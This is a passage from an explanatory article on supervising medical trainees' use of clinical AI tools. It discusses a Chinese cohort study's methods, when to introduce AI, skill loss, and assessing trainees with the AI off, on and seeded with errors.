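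The supervisor first asks the student to explain the plan and identify where the AI's recommendation differs. They then examine what each assessment is based on. For example, the tool may have given a lot of weight to the words "chest pain" without receiving the examination findings.

The supervisor and student compare the consequences of being wrong, which are an unnecessary night in hospital or a heart attack at home. The supervisor also asks what would change the student's mind. They might settle on a third plan, such as repeating the troponin test in the emergency department and sending the patient home if the results are normal. Once they decide, they work out how to record their reasons, explain the plan to the patient and arrange follow-up.

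In another of Heslin's cases, a resident wants to treat a man's pneumonia with tablets at home, but the AI gives a 23% probability that this will fail and recommends admission. That figure means the tablets would work for about three in four such patients. It doesn't show how many would do better in hospital, though its precision can make it look decisive. A supervisor could ask the resident how the results of hospital treatment would compare.

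SEED starts only when the trainee and the AI disagree. This is an important limitation, because a student who adopts the AI's answer before speaking to the supervisor has no disagreement to discuss. DEFT-AI suits that student better, because the supervisor asks about the use of AI even when the plan looks right.

Heslin also suggests asking the AI why its recommendation differs. This needs care, because explanations made students in the Wuhan experiment more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis. The student should check each reason against the patient rather than judge it by how convincing it sounds.

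SEED is also untested. Heslin leaves to future work whether it is practical and whether trainees learn from it. Its questions are sensible and easy to try, but a supervisor should not expect trainees to be right in most of these disagreements. If the tool is usually better than the trainee, the disagreements will most often show the trainee what they missed.

### A year of supervised use in China

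The longest study of supervised AI use followed 372 fourth- and fifth-year medical students from three Chinese universities through 12 months of hospital placements (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*). The students completed surveys at the start, after six months and at the end. Senior doctors supervised them as they used image detectors and software that suggested diagnoses from the patient's record.

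Students rated themselves from 1 to 7 on how actively they used AI, how well they understood it ("AI literacy") and how critically they thought. Over the year, average AI use rose from 3.12 to 5.41, AI literacy from 3.45 to 5.67 and critical thinking from 4.23 to 4.78. Every student had AI, so we can't tell from these increases what it contributed. Students would probably gain confidence in their thinking during a year on the wards even without it.

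Yang and colleagues therefore compared students who used AI more with those who used it less, using a cross-lagged model. This predicts each later score from the student's earlier scores. In simplified form:

*Critical thinking at six months* = a × *critical thinking at the start* + b × *AI use at the start* + other factors

If b is above zero, students who used AI more at the start tended to have higher critical thinking scores six months later than students who started with the same score but used AI less. Unlike a single survey, the model accounts for the possibility that good thinkers were already using AI more. Researchers can also use it to check whether AI use predicts later thinking better than thinking predicts later AI use.

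The study cannot establish that AI use caused the difference. A conscientious student might use every available tool and improve faster, and a good supervisor might encourage both. The model also mixes lasting differences between students with changes in individual students over time, so it does not show that students improved more in the months when they used AI more.

Yang and colleagues report a b of 0.234 in standard deviations, or about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale for a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average. Even this modest figure is doubtful, because the correlations published in the same paper imply a value of about 0.06 after adjusting for starting critical thinking and AI literacy, which could be due to chance. The full model also adjusted for age, gender and grades, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

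The paper's main conclusion, that AI use improves critical thinking partly by improving AI literacy, has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues attribute 38% of the association to this route, but their own estimates give 60% (0.142 out of 0.237).

The larger weakness is that nobody tested the students' critical thinking; the scale asked them to rate statements such as "I monitor my reasoning processes during diagnostic decision-making". A student who defers to the AI without noticing could sincerely agree. Students also judge their own performance badly. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year students working with virtual patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had done.

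The scales also overlap. On the AI-use scale, students rated how critically they evaluated the AI's recommendations, so those who see themselves as critical would tend to score highly on both scales.

The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) suggests that supervision may explain why the students in China seemed to benefit from AI while those in Teng and colleagues' trial of misleading explanations did worse. That is possible. All of the students in China had supervisors and none of those in the trial did, but the two studies also differed in almost every other way, including the students' experience and what the researchers measured. To find out whether supervision matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the AI the same, and then test the students without AI.

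### Whether to wait before introducing AI

Teachers disagree about how early students should start using these tools. Cottingham summarises three routes to never-skilling that Nan Liu's team at Duke-NUS proposes. Students may never develop clinical reasoning because the AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust its output and when to verify it. They may also stop monitoring their own reasoning and so not notice when they are unsure.

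Nan Liu wants students to show that they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. They would then practise finding and correcting its errors, and only later learn to work with it on real decisions. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly proposes that hospitals should perhaps restrict access to AI until trainees have basic clinical competence.

The case for waiting is that checking an answer takes much of the same knowledge as producing one. In the eardrum experiment, students abandoned right answers after wrong advice slightly more often than they corrected wrong answers after right advice. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) adds that junior clinicians may lack the experience to notice when the AI has missed context or made a flawed assumption.

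Laurah Turner's college at Cincinnati uses AI exercises from first-year science classes through to hospital placements. Her team laid the foundation for its first application over a weekend in 2022. Students help design and test each tool, and the team introduces it when about 80% certain that it is ready. The University of Virginia also introduces AI early, according to the UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education*. Students in a foundational clinical course there use it alongside traditional resources to work out possible diagnoses and treatment plans.

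The best argument for teaching students about AI early is that many already use chatbots on their own. If a medical school waits until the third year, students will probably use them before then without being taught how. Early exercises also let students see the AI make mistakes when no patient is at risk.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because Nan Liu's condition applies to AI as a clinical tool, while much of Turner's work involves AI as a teacher. A first-year student can answer an AI tutor's questions about heart failure without using AI to diagnose a patient. The Virginia course is harder to reconcile with waiting, because its students do use AI to diagnose. It would be useful to compare their later unaided diagnoses with those of similar students who started using AI a year after them.

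Tsim and colleagues object to fixed stages for a whole year group because what matters is whether a particular student is ready for a particular task. This fits the Iliad trial, in which students' scores on one case poorly predicted their scores on another. A student might be ready to use AI for a common rash but not for an irregular heartbeat.

Their alternative, SCAN, sorts tasks into four types. AI can do a task that the learner knows nothing about (substitute), extend what a skilled learner can do (complement) or support a learner who still makes the judgement (aid). The learner does the remaining tasks with a human expert (non-negotiable). But SCAN relies on students to judge their own knowledge when they open the tool, and the virtual-patient study suggests that many would overestimate it. A short test without AI for each kind of task would be a safer guide, though it would be far more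 work for teachers than one rule for everybody.

### Struggle, and skills worth giving up

A related disagreement is about how much trainees should practise unaided. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want hospitals to schedule practice without any digital aids, and to accept some inefficiency and risk, because they see difficulty as part of learning. The experiments on deliberate reflection partly support them, since students benefited a week later but not on the day of practice.

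But difficulty is not valuable in itself. In one of those experiments, students learned more from a worked example than from unguided reflection. Trainees should also take the risk with simulated patients where possible, and with real patients only if a senior doctor is checking the work.

Some tasks may not be worth learning to do without software. Grover, in *Neverskilling*, gives the example of complex dose calculations, such as those for chemotherapy, which electronic prescribing systems now handle. Few teachers would insist that every doctor still be able to do them by hand, provided that the hospital audits the system and has other safety checks. Grover puts finding polyps in a middle category, in which doctors could rely on software for routine work but would need a minimum level of unaided skill for when it fails. Grover would not give up the skills of clinical reasoning, recognising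 a deteriorating patient and talking to patients.

Losing a skill to AI isn't always harmful, but checking a system's output may require part of the skill it replaced. A doctor who can't calculate a chemotherapy dose by hand still needs to notice one that is ten times too high. Schools could therefore stop teaching the full calculation but keep testing whether students can estimate a reasonable dose.

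Ong and colleagues compare the debate with the arrival of calculators in schools, where pupils kept their basic mathematics skills because schools adapted. They acknowledge that the comparison may fail because a calculator does arithmetic, whereas current AI increasingly does the interpretation and judgement that make up clinical expertise.

### Testing with AI off, on and wrong

Someone has to check what trainees can do without AI, however early they start using it. *AI In Dental Education* defines the central failure as letting students progress without competence that is independent of AI, and shifts responsibility for this from individual students towards course design, assessment design and how institutions are run. A school that only tests students while they are using the software can't know whether they have that competence.

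Grover recommends assessing how trainees perform without AI, how they perform with it, and how well they supervise it. A colonoscopy trainee would inspect the bowel adequately in a small number of patients without detection software, use the software without investigating every false alarm, and explain how it might fail.

A few patients are enough to check technique, such as whether the trainee looks behind folds, but too few to measure the adenoma detection rate. An endoscopist whose true rate is 30% would typically find adenomas in 2 to 10 of 20 patients, a measured rate of 10% to 50%. Assessing how trainees read images is much easier, because every trainee can read the same 100 stored scans with known answers.

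Exercises with planted faults test how well trainees supervise the AI. *From authoring to editing* proposes one in which students review an AI scribe's note after a simulated consultation and correct invented facts, omissions and statements credited to the wrong person. Students would start these exercises before their main hospital placements and then apply the skill on the wards. They need the practice, since Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

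The scoring has to count good advice that the trainee rejects as well as bad advice that they accept. Suppose an exercise contains 20 AI answers, 5 of them wrong. A trainee who rejects 8 answers, including 4 of the wrong ones, has caught 80% of the errors but also rejected 4 of the 15 right answers. If the teacher counted only the errors caught, a trainee who rejected all 20 would get full marks.

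Students who know that an exercise contains errors will look harder for them than they would on a busy ward. Teachers could get a more realistic result by adding a few errors to ordinary simulations without telling students, and could then discuss the errors afterwards. They should not do this when students are caring for real patients.

Classroom sessions can also teach trainees to question AI. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which medical residents used a language model live, then compared and discussed its answers. Comparing answers quickly shows residents that a model can respond differently to the same clinical problem. But doctors in Pakistan made many errors after bad AI advice despite a 20-hour course, so a programme shouldn't treat workshop attendance as evidence that residents can catch mistakes.

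Written work needs to be tested differently because a chatbot can produce it. El Tarhouny and Farghaly recommend assessing the process more than the product. A supervisor could ask a resident to explain two decisions in a note, or to say how the plan would change if one test result were different. At Johns Hopkins, students defend their diagnoses of AI-generated cases in a conversation with the AI. That is good practice, but a human examiner is probably a better judge of the reasoning, because some models easily accepted a wrong diagnosis when a clinician argued for it.

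Periodic practice without AI could help maintain skills as well as measure them. Grover suggests turning detection software on for some colonoscopy sessions and off for others, and having trainees write some clinic notes alone before comparing them with an AI draft. It is unclear how much unaided practice is enough. The Polish endoscopists alternated in a similar way and their unaided detection still fell, though the cause is uncertain, so a hospital that adopts mixed sessions should keep checking unaided results.

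### Guidance from professional bodies

In 2025, the Association of American Medical Colleges published the second version of its principles for responsible AI use in medical education. Tsim and colleagues describe seven principles and a checklist for writing policies. They think such guidance applies to whole groups of students and doesn't help much when one student is deciding whether to open a chatbot.

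The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programmes, uses staged descriptions of residents' skills called Milestones. In *Advancing AI Competency in Graduate Medical Education*, Mahmud, Jadotte and Lane propose a set of AI skills to match them, but this is not a council rule. The German radiation oncology society's *DEGRO consensus framework for undergraduate radiation therapy teaching in Germany* covers how students use AI in their studies and what they should know about it.

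*What and when* used a Delphi study, in which a panel gives opinions over several rounds until it reaches agreement, to decide what medical students should learn about AI and at what stage. The panel included students and teachers, and experts from several countries reviewed the resulting list of skills. The researchers state that their study does not show that learning these skills improves clinical reasoning or patient safety. They recommend testing students before and after the teaching, following them over time and revising the list regularly.

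Hospital policies can also encourage deference by accident. Heslin suggests that hospitals declare the treating clinician responsible for every decision and standardize how clinicians document departures from AI recommendations. These records could be useful for teaching. But if residents have to write a justification only when they disagree with the AI, the easiest choice at the end of a long shift is to agree. Under a fairer policy, they would write a sentence of reasoning in both cases, at least for important decisions.

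### Newly hired nurses, pharmacists and other staff

These proposals mainly concern medical students and residents, and the study by Yang and colleagues followed only students. Their results may not apply to a newly hired nurse or pharmacist, who already has a licence and may have worked elsewhere for years. A new manager can't tell from a certificate whether an experienced recruit has lost a skill or a recent graduate never learned it.

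New staff also learn from colleagues how seriously to take the software. Heslin cites research showing that clinicians override a large proportion of alerts about drug interactions and doses, often because there are too many or they seem irrelevant to the patient. A new pharmacist who sees colleagues close these alerts within a second may learn to do the same, even when an alert is right. A course about the dangers of trusting AI could make this under-reliance worse.

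An employer could adapt the methods used with students for a new pharmacist without much difficulty. In the first weeks, the pharmacist might check 40 past prescriptions with the alerts off, then another 40 of similar difficulty with them on, including some false alerts and some errors the software missed. The results would show which mistakes the pharmacist catches alone, and whether they ignore good alerts or rely on alerts too much. Repeating the exercise with new prescriptions a year later would show whether the pharmacist's unaided skill had changed, but the employer would need a comparison group to tell whether the software was the reason.
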